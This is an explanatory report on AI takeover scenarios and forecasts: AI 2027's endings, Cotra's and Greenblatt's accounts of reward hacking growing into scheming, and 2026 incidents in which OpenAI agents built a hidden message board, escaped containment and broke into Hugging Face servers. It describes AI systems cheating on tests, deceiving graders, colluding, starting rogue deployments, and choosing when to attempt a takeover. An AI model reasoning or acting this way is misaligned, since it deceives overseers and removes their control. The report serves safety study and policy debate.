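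Losing control of AI does not slow technical progress in this ending. A forecaster who ignored takeover would still have got the dates of the technical milestones right and been wrong only about who was in charge. OpenBrain has a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task, by December 2027. Its factories and their Chinese counterparts make a million robots a month by the end of 2028, and the robot economy can double in size in about a year. AI 2027 defends that rate by comparing it with today's car factories, which can produce their own weight in vehicles within a year. By 2035, rings of satellites circle the sun.

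### The slowdown ending

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate. It brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who question isolated copies about their past work. Because the copies can no longer coordinate their answers, they contradict one another. The researchers discover that Agent-4 had largely worked out how neural networks function and hidden this from them. OpenBrain then shuts it down.

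The company then builds Safer-1, which reasons in English. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4 by then, and it is still misaligned. But people can read its thoughts, so it can't plot without being noticed. Researchers try many training methods and check each one by comparing the system's thoughts with the Spec. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. Safer-3 follows in February. It speeds up research 200-fold and is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Safer-4 is superintelligent by April.

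The slowdown therefore delays superintelligence by only about four months. OpenBrain also loses its lead over DeepCent, but regains it after the government shuts down the AI projects of OpenBrain's American rivals and sells OpenBrain most of their computing power. The short delay is the most optimistic part of this ending, because it depends on researchers solving alignment in about three months once they can read an AI's thoughts.

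Even then, people keep control only partly by luck. AI systems write most of the argument that Safer-4 is safe, and if that argument were wrong, the researchers would not find out until it was too late. China's misaligned AI secretly negotiates with Safer-4 for a share of the resources in space. A small committee of executives and officials ends up with enormous power. *AI 2027* favors the decision to slow down but warns that this ending is not a recommendation. The ending is meant as the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point.

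### The original forecast

The 2025 forecast relied on measurements of AI's "time horizon" by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the longest software tasks that AI can complete reliably. The AI Futures Project started from a horizon of 30 minutes that doubled in four months, and assumed that each further doubling would be 15% easier. It expected AI to match the best programmers once the horizon passed about a year.

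Going from 30 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 12 doublings. At four months each, AI would get there in about April 2029. If each doubling takes 15% less time than the one before, the total is

4 × (1 − 0.85^12) / 0.15 ≈ 23 months

which gives March 2027, the date in the scenario. The two-year difference comes entirely from the assumption that the doublings speed up.

For the next step, from a superhuman coder to a SAR, the authors estimated that people working alone would need about three and a half years, or 42 months. They then assumed that AI would raise the multiplier exponentially from 5 to 25 along the way. If *x* is the share of the distance covered, the time needed is

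42 × ∫₀¹ *dx* / (5 · 5^*x*) ≈ 4.2 months

The scenario allows five months for this step, from March to August. The result depends heavily on the two multipliers, which were rough estimates. If AI sped up research half as much throughout, the step would take more than eight months.

### How the forecast has changed

In December 2025 the group replaced this method with the three-stage AI Futures Model, which it presented in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model works with "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in software. At first it still used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. The authors' median dates have since moved back and forth by several years:

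| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The Automated Coder is a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder, so the forecasts lengthened in December 2025 by more than the difference in dates.

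In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought their dates forward by roughly a year and a half, mainly because AI had improved at coding faster than they expected. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon required of an Automated Coder from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

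In August the group added two other ways to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, uses "uplift", or how much AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that its excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess would then take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, so an Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

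The forecast date depends heavily on the estimate of current uplift. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, and a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 would move the date to about May 2029, and starting from 4 to about September 2027. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made the group somewhat more confident. But Lifland still gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

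### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues all expected a SAR, a harder milestone, to arrive in 2027. They also put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) arriving before 2028 at 35–65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They changed their forecasts mainly because of a METR report on Anthropic, from which they inferred that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its past rate. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4%. This estimate put AI's contribution to progress five months ahead of the scenario, though in August the group had judged overall progress to be 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

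They used six methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive:

| Method | Date of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on a general index of AI capabilities | July or December 2027 |
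| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Several of these methods could be too conservative because they do not account for AI speeding up research further, and staff reports could be too optimistic. The February date moves later if the model must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because most runs that match only the November figure assume faster growth.

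The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures. If Anthropic is unusual, or if its staff misjudge how much AI helps them, several of the dates would be wrong in the same direction. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They could not firmly explain why the AI Futures Model had been so far off. Their forecast moved this far in three months and could move again, but the group now considers an early SAR much more likely than it did in the summer.

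### Criticisms and the authors' replies

Many readers took the title as a prediction that powerful AI would arrive in 2027. A note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 explained that 2027 had been the authors' most likely year, but that their median dates were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, published alongside the scenario, co-author Scott Alexander had suggested treating it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four-fifths of possible futures would be slower. The clarification is fair, but a precise story with one year in its title was likely to be read as a forecast for that year.

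Another objection is that the story needs too many things to happen on schedule. AI 2027 acknowledges that it is only one of many possible futures, and said in 2025 that progress during 2027 could plausibly be five times slower or faster. It is detailed so that people can check it and propose alternatives. The risk of takeover does not depend on most of the details, but it does require AI systems that do most of the research, hide goals of their own and keep their access after someone raises the alarm.

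Some critics argue that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent an intelligence explosion, however many AI researchers a company had. *AI 2027* answers that better researchers get more out of the same computing power, and that about half of AI's progress since 2020 came from better algorithms. The shortage still limits research in the scenario, where Agent-4's copies do as much thinking as 15 million people but speed up algorithmic progress only 50-fold. However, growing computing power may explain some of the past gains credited to better algorithms.

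The use of time horizons also drew criticism. People disagree strongly about whether the doublings will keep getting faster, and that acceleration accounted for two years in the calculation above. It is also unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. In August, Lifland and colleagues accepted both points and said the method had "huge weaknesses". They gave more weight to uplift, where the exact shape of the trend matters less.

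The blog Second Thoughts questioned the authors' April 2026 claim that real progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. It pointed out that the authors' own estimate put uplift at only 17% of what they had predicted, and that the 65% came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and the construction of data centres. The authors' side replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but it is weak evidence of how much AI speeds up research. The August update answered more directly that the group had lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario, which made later progress look slower by comparison. METR's November estimate, if it is right, is a stronger reply than either.

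Lifland and colleagues admit that their predictions about China have been less accurate. In the scenario, China brings its AI companies together in mid-2026 and gives them priority for computing power. By August the researchers had seen no sign of this. The error matters because OpenBrain's main reason for not shelving Agent-4 is that DeepCent is only two months behind. If China were further behind, OpenBrain could pause with less risk of losing its lead and the committee might vote differently, although competition from other American companies could also discourage a pause.

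Readers have also doubted that any AI could talk people into giving up control. *AI 2027* leaves open whether a superintelligence could persuade anyone of anything. In the scenario, Agent-5 relies on ordinary lobbying and office politics, and most of its influence comes from being useful. *AI 2027* argues that the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at lobbying and office politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because many powerful people already want to believe that it is safe.

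### The call to slow down

Kokotajlo and colleagues have since published a plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it describes a deal between the United States and China to ban runaway intelligence explosions, with checks that each side is complying. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade of work on alignment and on spreading the technology's power widely. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* allows only a few months for much the same work. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote both scenarios, called the current course "really scary" in Axios' *First look* (2026) and said that development should take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

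After the November forecast, Lifland and colleagues called more urgently for companies to pause frontier AI development or slow it substantially, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They cited the danger of misalignment and also warned that China could probably steal the method for training a SAR, and perhaps the trained model itself. An American company that raced to stay ahead of China might then lose its lead anyway, after giving up time it could have spent on alignment.

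## From cheating on tasks to seizing control in Cotra's and Greenblatt's scenarios

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 schemes because training has given it goals of its own. Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt have each described how a takeover could start with a more ordinary habit, getting high scores for work the AI has not done properly. Cotra's argument was almost entirely theoretical when she made it in 2022. Greenblatt's version, from August 2026, starts with behaviour that people have since observed. In both, AI systems seize control only after they take over AI research, but the causes arise much earlier.

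### Cotra's argument of 2022

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra imagined a company called Magma that trains one model, Alex, to do the work of a scientist. Alex first learns to predict text and images and to imitate how people use computers. Magma then applies reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward. Some rewards come from human judges and others from automatic measures such as a game score.

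The argument rests on three assumptions. First, Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, and does not stop before the model could defeat all of humanity. Second, its training method, applied to larger models and harder tasks, is enough to produce such a model. Third, Magma works hard on everyday safety but takes only the most obvious precautions against a takeover. Cotra thought a takeover more likely than not if all three held, but did not claim that they would. Cotra adopted the first and third to see what would happen if nobody made a special effort.

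The problem starts with judges' mistakes. If a judge believes something false, Alex earns more reward by repeating it than by correcting it. In Cotra's example, the Catholic Church trains Alex in the 1400s, and a model that discovered that the Earth moves around the Sun would do better to keep quiet. Judges also overrate charm and quick fixes. Alex can exploit these weaknesses because it understands its own situation. Magma could hardly prevent this, since an AI that automates AI research has to know how companies train and grade models. Cotra called the result "playing the training game", meaning that Alex does whatever earns reward, including looking honest and safe.

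Hiring better judges changes which behavior is rewarded, but a model playing the training game can still be honest whenever honesty earns the most reward. A truly honest model can at best match its reward, and only if deception never earns more anywhere in training. One objection is that training might settle on honesty anyway, because honesty is a simpler strategy. Cotra replied that training may well fall short of the best strategy in many strange ways, but probably not in the ways most convenient for people.

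Alex does little harm while it stays in the lab. Magma then puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to work on research, including research on Alex itself. AI research is then fully automated, and people can judge the results only by crude signs such as rising profits. If Alex still seeks reward, it could now get more of it by seizing control of whatever determines it. It might capture the data centre that stores the scores, coerce the people who enter them, or give those people false reports. Magma cannot remove this incentive by always giving the maximum reward, because Alex would then have no reason to improve.

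A simple inequality captures the choice. Let the maximum reward be 1. Alex expects *V* if it keeps cooperating and *F* if it attempts a takeover and fails. With a chance *p* of success, an attempt pays when

*p* > (*V* − *F*) / (1 − *F*)

If *V* is 0.9 and failure earns nothing, Alex should wait until its chance of success exceeds 90%. If Magma sets the penalty for failure at −9, the threshold rises to 99%. Harsher penalties deter hasty attempts but not an AI that is almost certain to win, because nobody can punish a successful coup. Cotra therefore expected punishment for failed attempts to make Alex more patient.

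Alex might not care about reward itself. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people want money, company and prestige. Cotra thought most goals Alex might acquire would be easier to pursue without people in charge. Alex might want to help people, but to keep that goal through training, it would have had to lie whenever lying earned more reward. Many other goals would have produced the same behaviour, so training gives little reason to expect that Alex wants to help.

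### What has changed since 2022

Models now reason openly about how people will grade them. OpenAI has published examples in which a model considers whether a "hidden evaluation" would catch it if it falsified its answers to a survey about power-seeking. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that increasingly favoured hints about reward over direct instructions as training raised its capabilities. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) found that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, though the evidence is mixed on whether they cheat more often. Cotra, who now works at METR, helped to investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Cotra said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* (2026) that the incident "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get".

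Everyday misbehaviour has turned out to be more visible than Cotra expected. In her 2022 scenario, basic precautions remove nearly all of it, including costly accidents such as deleting a whole codebase, and Alex looks safe until it moves to seize control. But in April 2026, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that AI agents sometimes delete files, use access keys they should not and cross security boundaries. This gives people more warning than they have in Cotra's scenario. Today's models are far less capable than Alex, though, so later ones may hide their misbehaviour better.

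Greenblatt doubts that current models are pursuing a single coherent goal, and thinks their behaviour looks more like a jumble of habits that did well in training, many of them the equivalent of subconscious. In the LessWrong discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, participants also disagreed about whether current models play the training game at all, that is, whether they actively model their training and act to score well in it.

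### How a trick becomes a habit

Greenblatt's scenario, described on the Dwarkesh Podcast, begins with the AI of 2026, when people still direct the research and AI research parity is some way off. Training rewards a model for cheating on a task if nobody notices. At first the model learns only specific ways to cheat. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, would write the expected answers to a test directly into its program, presumably because training had rewarded that exact trick.

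More recent models seem to have learned a broader tendency to seek a high score by any available means. In one 2026 test, a model invented a second online user to vouch for malicious code it wanted a stranger to accept. This led Dwarkesh Patel to think that a model might care about the result itself and find new ways to get it. He had previously thought that training could strengthen only the particular cheats that occurred in it. If that were true, cheating could never lead to a takeover, because no training exercise involves taking over the world.

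Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, tested how far the habit of cheating spreads. With Greenblatt as their mentor, they trained two openly available models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on coding tasks that offered many ways to cheat, without telling the models what those ways were. Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. When the researchers protected the tests, GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran them with a dummy that always reported success.

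The cheating spread to unfamiliar tasks, but unevenly. The models often tried one trick and gave up, even where a little exploration would have revealed an easy way to cheat. On six tests for wider misalignment, including sabotage and pretending to be aligned, training made no difference and scores stayed near zero. Even when the researchers told the models during training that cheating was a sign of a broken, misaligned model, and kept rewarding them for cheating, they found no wider effect. They concluded that the models had learned a set of tricks and only a slight drive to use them.

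Earlier work at Anthropic had found the opposite. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, models that learned to cheat in the company's coding environments also became willing to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious people. Anthropic's researchers had first trained those models on documents describing the cheats, which may have led the models to associate cheating with a malicious character. When the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment on open models, wider misalignment appeared only occasionally.

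Greenblatt's scenario requires a strong, general drive for a high score, though not malice. The experiment found only a weak drive, possibly because the training was too short or too limited to coding. The evidence so far supports the scenario's first step, that training rewards cheating, much better than the claim that cheating grows into a general motive.

### Whether punishment teaches honesty

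An AI that cheats is less useful, so companies have good reason to respond. In Greenblatt's scenario, they build better detectors, punish the cheats they catch and train their models on real work as well as exercises. Only cheats that fool the detectors survive. If staff discover a cheat months later and train against it, the AI has a reason to hide the next one even longer. Meanwhile, AI systems are doing much more of the companies' research, though Greenblatt does not say exactly how much.

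Patel objected that punishment could just as easily teach honesty. He noted that parents punish children for stealing biscuits, and the children seldom grow up to rob their parents. Greenblatt replied that children have social instincts from evolution, and that no child goes through millions of trials in which theft is sometimes rewarded. Patel pointed out that companies can also apply far more pressure towards good behaviour than parents can, because they can copy a model, place it in thousands of artificial temptations and adjust it after each one. Greenblatt accepted that this made the balance unclear, but said that in practice raising people produces more honest colleagues than training AI does.

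A simple example shows when cheating would score higher than honest work. Suppose a model gets 1 point for apparent success, 0 for an honest failure and −1 if the grader catches it cheating. If the grader catches a fraction *d* of cheats, cheating scores 1 − 2*d* on average. On a task where honest work succeeds 80% of the time, cheating scores higher only if the grader catches fewer than 10% of cheats. On a task where honest work succeeds 10% of the time, that threshold rises to 45%. This fits Greenblatt's observation that models cheat most on tasks at the limit of their ability. A heavier penalty lowers both thresholds, but some cheats may be so hard to detect that they still score higher on average.

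Training would then reward honesty on some tasks and cheating on others. Greenblatt thinks punishment generalises to some extent, and that a model might learn to cheat only in a few narrow situations, which would be fairly harmless. The worry is that people will consistently miss whole categories of cheating, and that the simplest thing for the model to learn will be to cheat whenever people can't find out.

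Patel also pointed to Anthropic's alignment audits, which give each new model chances to misbehave, for example by copying itself out of the company. Misbehaviour in these audits has broadly fallen since Claude Sonnet 4, even though reinforcement learning has grown from a negligible share of training to what Patel guessed was nearly half. Greenblatt suspects that the models usually recognise that they are being tested. Since early 2025, Greenblatt had expected bad behaviour to become rarer while the worst cases became more serious. This has roughly happened, except that bad behaviour has recently become more frequent, including in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which showed more of several kinds of misbehaviour than its predecessor.

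Patel asked how anyone could prove the theory wrong if better results can mean greater danger. Greenblatt said that better scores are still somewhat reassuring, but that a fixed test becomes easier for each new model. A fairer test would use tasks at the limit of the model's ability. Anthropic described its Mythos Preview model as its best-aligned by a significant margin, but Redwood Research notes that it cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, much like earlier models.

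In April, Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the misbehaviour described in the Redwood post would be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear, but expected similar problems to persist on work that even experts find hard to judge. If Greenblatt would still be worried after such an improvement, the forecasts do little to settle the argument with Patel. Cotra warned in 2022 that both sides might keep citing the same evidence for years.

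### Why research could outrun alignment

The scenario becomes much more dangerous as AI research approaches full automation, because AI may speed up some kinds of research far more than others. A company can create thousands of small exercises with clear scores, such as training a small model to a given accuracy as quickly as possible. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt argued that such work suits AI even better than mathematics does. A researcher can tell when they are halfway to doubling training speed, but may not be able to tell whether an unfinished proof is close to complete. Separate improvements also usually add up.

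Patel doubted that such exercises would teach an AI to come up with ideas like scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with size and data. Greenblatt thought machine learning depends less than mathematics on deep ideas and more on good intuition about many small details.

Alignment research has fewer clear measures of success. For instance, someone has to judge what risks a new training method might create in future models. Greenblatt thinks companies already find it much easier to hire people who can improve part of the training process than people who can make such judgments. AI is also worse at this kind of work. In Redwood Research's April post, Greenblatt reported that Anthropic's models often stopped early on large projects, claimed to have finished and played down what was missing. On some very hard tasks, they cheated well over half the time. Having another copy review the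 work helped, but the reviewers were surprisingly easy to fool. Runs that cheated could look better while achieving less.

If AI sped up capabilities research tenfold and alignment research threefold, one year would bring ten years of progress on capabilities but only three on alignment. Greenblatt calls the result a "slopocalypse", in which the AI systems running the research are careless about risks that nobody measures and build successors that are more misaligned and better at covering up problems. Today a company's staff can notice bad behaviour, trace it to a training exercise and correct the exercise. They can no longer do this once they understand neither the exercises nor the behaviour.

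Companies need reliable AI for their own research, so they have a commercial reason to fix some of this. Greenblatt expects this incentive to help, but a company could automate its research after fixing the problem only for tasks with clear scores. Methods that made good behaviour spread to every kind of task would also help alignment, provided the AI was not already scheming.

In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Alex Mallen, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood Research, considers the more hopeful possibility that careless AI might slow development and give people more time to do the safety work themselves. But Mallen thinks that carelessness probably slows capabilities research less than safety research, and that AI could speed up capabilities research enormously while being too careless to help much with safety.

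*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a Windows on Theory post by someone who works on alignment, rejects the idea that current models are aligned well enough to take over alignment research. In April, Greenblatt forecast that the main problem at the start of full automation would probably be bad work that looks good. On that view, AI systems would not yet be plotting against people when research became fully automated, but people would be losing the ability to tell whether they were.

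### Why separate AI systems might join in

After full automation, companies organise AI systems well beyond human ability into large teams with ambitious objectives. Training rewards the team's apparent success, so it also rewards members for cheating together. A company could assign another AI to report them, but staff might investigate its warning and find nothing because the scheme is too complicated for them to follow. The company also can't easily train an AI to report schemes that its staff would not recognise. The warning might also come only when AI systems were already seizing control, and the only useful response then would be to shut down the chips at once.

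Patel could imagine one team cheating, but not billions of AI systems from different companies joining the same revolt. An AI that has learned to work for its own company has no obvious reason to help a rival's AI. Greenblatt gave two reasons they might act alike. Companies train new models partly on material from old ones, so the models share traits. AI systems may also store what they learn in shared memories that people cannot read. Companies might trade or merge these memories for business reasons, which would give the systems a private way to communicate. If one group started a takeover, others might decide it was a good moment to join.

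Mallen's analysis strengthens Patel's objection. An AI whose only goal is a high score on its own task would report another AI if reporting earned points. Redwood Research therefore sees promise in using copies of a model to monitor each other, which would be much riskier if they all shared a long-term goal. However, a more ambitious AI could promise the others high scores in return for their help. The promise would be easy to keep after a takeover, so the others might believe it once a takeover looked likely to succeed.

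Greenblatt also described a takeover that needs far fewer participants. The AI systems responsible for aligning the next model could secretly give it the wrong values on their own, like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. They could do this as soon as a company handed alignment research over to them, which might be around full automation or somewhat before it, although the seizure of power would come later.

### Why a small cheat might not be enough

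An AI that wants a high score could break into OpenAI's servers, award itself full marks and stop. Patel asked why it would go on to take over the world. Greenblatt answered that if AI systems kept doing this, OpenAI would strengthen its defences and train its models not to attack it. The resulting models might pursue longer-term plans, or care about something broader than the recorded score. An AI assigned to design the next iPhone might really want to make a better one, and be willing to take over the world to do it. Once a takeover was easy enough, even an AI that smaller cheats would nearly satisfy might see it as the most reliable way to protect its score.

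This is the weakest step in the scenario. Mallen doubts that such a modest goal would directly motivate an AI to take over the world, and suggests that companies could give these systems most of what they want in return for good behaviour. By the inequality above, an AI that expected 99.9% of the maximum reward would need a chance of success above 99.9%, even if it lost only that reward by failing. But Mallen thinks a sufficiently capable AI could be that confident, and might trust its own control more than the promises of people during a chaotic transition.

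An AI that cares only about its current task cannot do much if the task lasts an hour, but it has far more scope if the task is to advance the whole field of AI. Companies could therefore divide work into small pieces, though this would be somewhat less efficient.

By the end of the interview, Patel accepted that cheating might continue for longer and become extremely destructive, but he still did not think a takeover was very likely. Greenblatt acknowledged that the arguments are complicated and hard to settle, and that a real takeover would probably happen for a reason neither had mentioned.

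### When hidden goals come first

Greenblatt also describes a route other than score-seeking, in which AI systems might form a long-term plan to take over and hide it from early on. For example, several systems with different misaligned urges might spend a long time thinking about what they want. One might write in a shared memory that they should lie in wait, and later systems might inherit the idea much as people inherit a culture. Staff might see some evidence of this but be unable to stop it.

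Only one AI would need to start the process. Redwood Research suggests that an ambitious goal could arise by chance, from an unusually ambitious task, or when an AI that wants reward realises that nobody is rewarding it any more and must decide what else to want. Goals that call for more helpers would then tend to spread. Mallen compares this to the spread of an accidental trait that led xAI's chatbot Grok to often call itself "MechaHitler" online for a period. That episode shows that a persona can spread between copies of a model, but a secret plan is much more complex than a persona.

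Companies could also unintentionally select for hidden goals, because they want models that score well in training and behave well with customers. A scheming AI does both, because it cheats when cheating helps it survive training and otherwise behaves as well as possible. More speculatively, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) suggests that an AI that cares about future rewards might behave like a schemer because it expects a later AI to take power and reward those who helped.

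This route could begin before score-seeking becomes dangerous. In April, Greenblatt thought scheming was less likely while models reasoned in readable text and had no large shared memory that people could not read. Greenblatt expected at least one of these conditions to change before full automation, and would then be much more worried about hidden plans. Such a plan could therefore exist while people still contributed substantially to research, but carrying it out would require more ability or access.

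### How AI systems could seize power

Greenblatt described several methods on the 80,000 Hours podcast in February 2025:

| Method | What the AI systems do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| New technology | Secretly develop powerful weapons, perhaps using nanotechnology | Research ability far beyond any human's |
| Persuasion | Quickly get people to act against their own interests | A level of persuasion that may be impossible |
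| Mass killing | Escape, build their own industry and release biological weapons | Roughly human ability, great speed and coordination, and robots or loyal people to run the industry |
| Waiting | Provide real benefits and falsify safety results while people hand over more power | People's continued trust |
| Robot coup | Seize power with robot armies that countries built to compete with each other | Large robot armies and a way around their off switches |

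Greenblatt thought waiting might be the most plausible. People would celebrate cures for diseases and rapid industrial growth, and might never discover that they had lost control. In principle, the AI systems could leave life on Earth pleasant and lie only about what they were doing in space.

All these methods would come after a company has automated its research, though Greenblatt thought a takeover could become plausible "pretty quickly" after that. Mass killing and a robot coup would not require AI far beyond human ability, so in principle they could happen soon after full automation. But both would need an industry or an army that AI systems could control, which might take longer to build than a better model.

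A takeover might begin with what Greenblatt calls a "rogue deployment", in which AI systems use a company's computers without its knowledge. They could do this because they write so much of the company's code so quickly that staff can no longer check what is running. They could then sabotage safety research or plan without supervision. Mallen thinks even somewhat weaker score-seeking systems might want to start a rogue deployment, just to explore without anyone watching. After that, they would have a strong reason to keep people from finding out. A rogue deployment could therefore happen before the AI systems were able to take over.

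A misaligned AI should wait to seize control if capabilities are improving faster than safeguards, because its chances of success are growing, and act early if safeguards are improving faster, before it loses its opportunity. It might also act early because it feared rival AI systems, expected people to become more careful, or was impatient. Greenblatt hopes that good safeguards would force early attempts, since people could probably stop some of them, study what went wrong and convince others of the danger. More attempts before full automation could therefore mean that the safeguards were working.

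### How aligned AI could align its successors

The same feedback loop could work in people's favour. Greenblatt told Patel that it would not be a shock if companies solved these problems in time and the AI systems that fully automated research were "really aligned". These systems would have faults only in a few unusual situations and would think carefully about the risks of the next generation. They would then take over safety research and build successors better aligned than themselves, which would do the same in turn.

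For this to work, people would need to understand training well enough to reward good safety research and to remove the causes of other misaligned goals before the handoff. The AI would need to be able to do safety research and to really want to do it well, including the parts nobody could check. The loop might also start late. In one version of the careless scenario, AI systems become capable and aligned enough to correct earlier mistakes in time.

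Inoculation prompting is one of several promising methods already available. Developers tell a model during training that cheating on the exercise is allowed, so the model may still cheat but does not learn to disobey people. Yudelson and Ivanov report that three measures worked in Anthropic's experiments on cheating: inoculation prompting, preventing the cheating, and adding more varied safety training. Redwood Research considers inoculation prompting promising but notes that it may work less well when AI systems begin to shape their own training.

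In the *Appendices* to the 2022 argument, published on Cold Takes, Cotra wrote that people would probably avoid a takeover only if they became worried enough to change how they train AI. Greenblatt is more open to the possibility that ordinary measures could be enough. Companies would have to spend time fixing the causes of cheating, test whether the fixes really worked and publish enough for outsiders to check. Greenblatt can easily imagine a situation that is "totally manageable but brutally mismanaged" because everyone is in a hurry.

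Extra time would help most around the point of full automation. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Greenblatt was much more optimistic about a future in which companies paused there for an extended period. People could then study AI systems roughly as capable as themselves and use those systems' work to make the next ones safer before going further.

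## What AI agents did without permission in 2026

Cotra's and Greenblatt's scenarios both start with AI systems that cheat for a high score. In 2026, agents went beyond cheating inside tests and broke into real computer systems that nobody had asked them to touch. This happened well before full automation, while people still directed the research at the companies involved. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) found in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, that companies had handed decision-making to AI less than any other part of the work.

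Apollo Research distinguishes three degrees of loss of control. A deviation is minor and short-lived. A bounded loss could do great damage, but people can still contain it, perhaps at great cost. Only a strict loss comes close to a takeover. Pistillo and colleagues describe the 2026 cases together as the first real-world series of bounded losses of control. That fits the largest of them, but several others look more like deviations.

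### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The most serious incident began with notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in a training run left the first note on May 12, using an internal software service to ask other agents about a missing file. OpenAI had not given these agents a way to communicate, but they turned the service into a message board and shared ways to reach the internet. On June 26 they gained administrator control of the service, and on July 4 their heavy use of it caused an outage.

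In late May, one OpenAI team had noticed an agent using the board, along with some of the forbidden internet access. The managers who dealt with the outage did not realise how much the agents were communicating. Staff rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and the tests resumed. Agents had a new board running by July 8.

In the tests, called ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI wanted to find out what its models could do, so it ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

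On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face login details that someone had left exposed online. The next day, agents began running their own commands on the company's servers. They reached dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using more AI to reconstruct over 17,000 recorded events. The company locked the remaining agents out on July 13 and made the attack public on July 16. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until July 20.

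By then, the agents had returned to OpenAI's internal network. On July 19, they gained full administrator access to a group of research computers, and a security alert that day led staff to discover what they were doing. OpenAI found no effect on customer data or its products. Still, this part of the incident matters most for takeover, because the agents gained control of machines that their own developer used for research. Such access can also outlast the agents that first obtain it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described a separate test in which another internal model made itself an administrator using material that earlier agents had left behind.

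OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed its largest training runs and began monitoring the reasoning of its more capable agents whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also training its models to stop and report when a task is impossible.

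### What the agents wanted

Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra of METR, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack.

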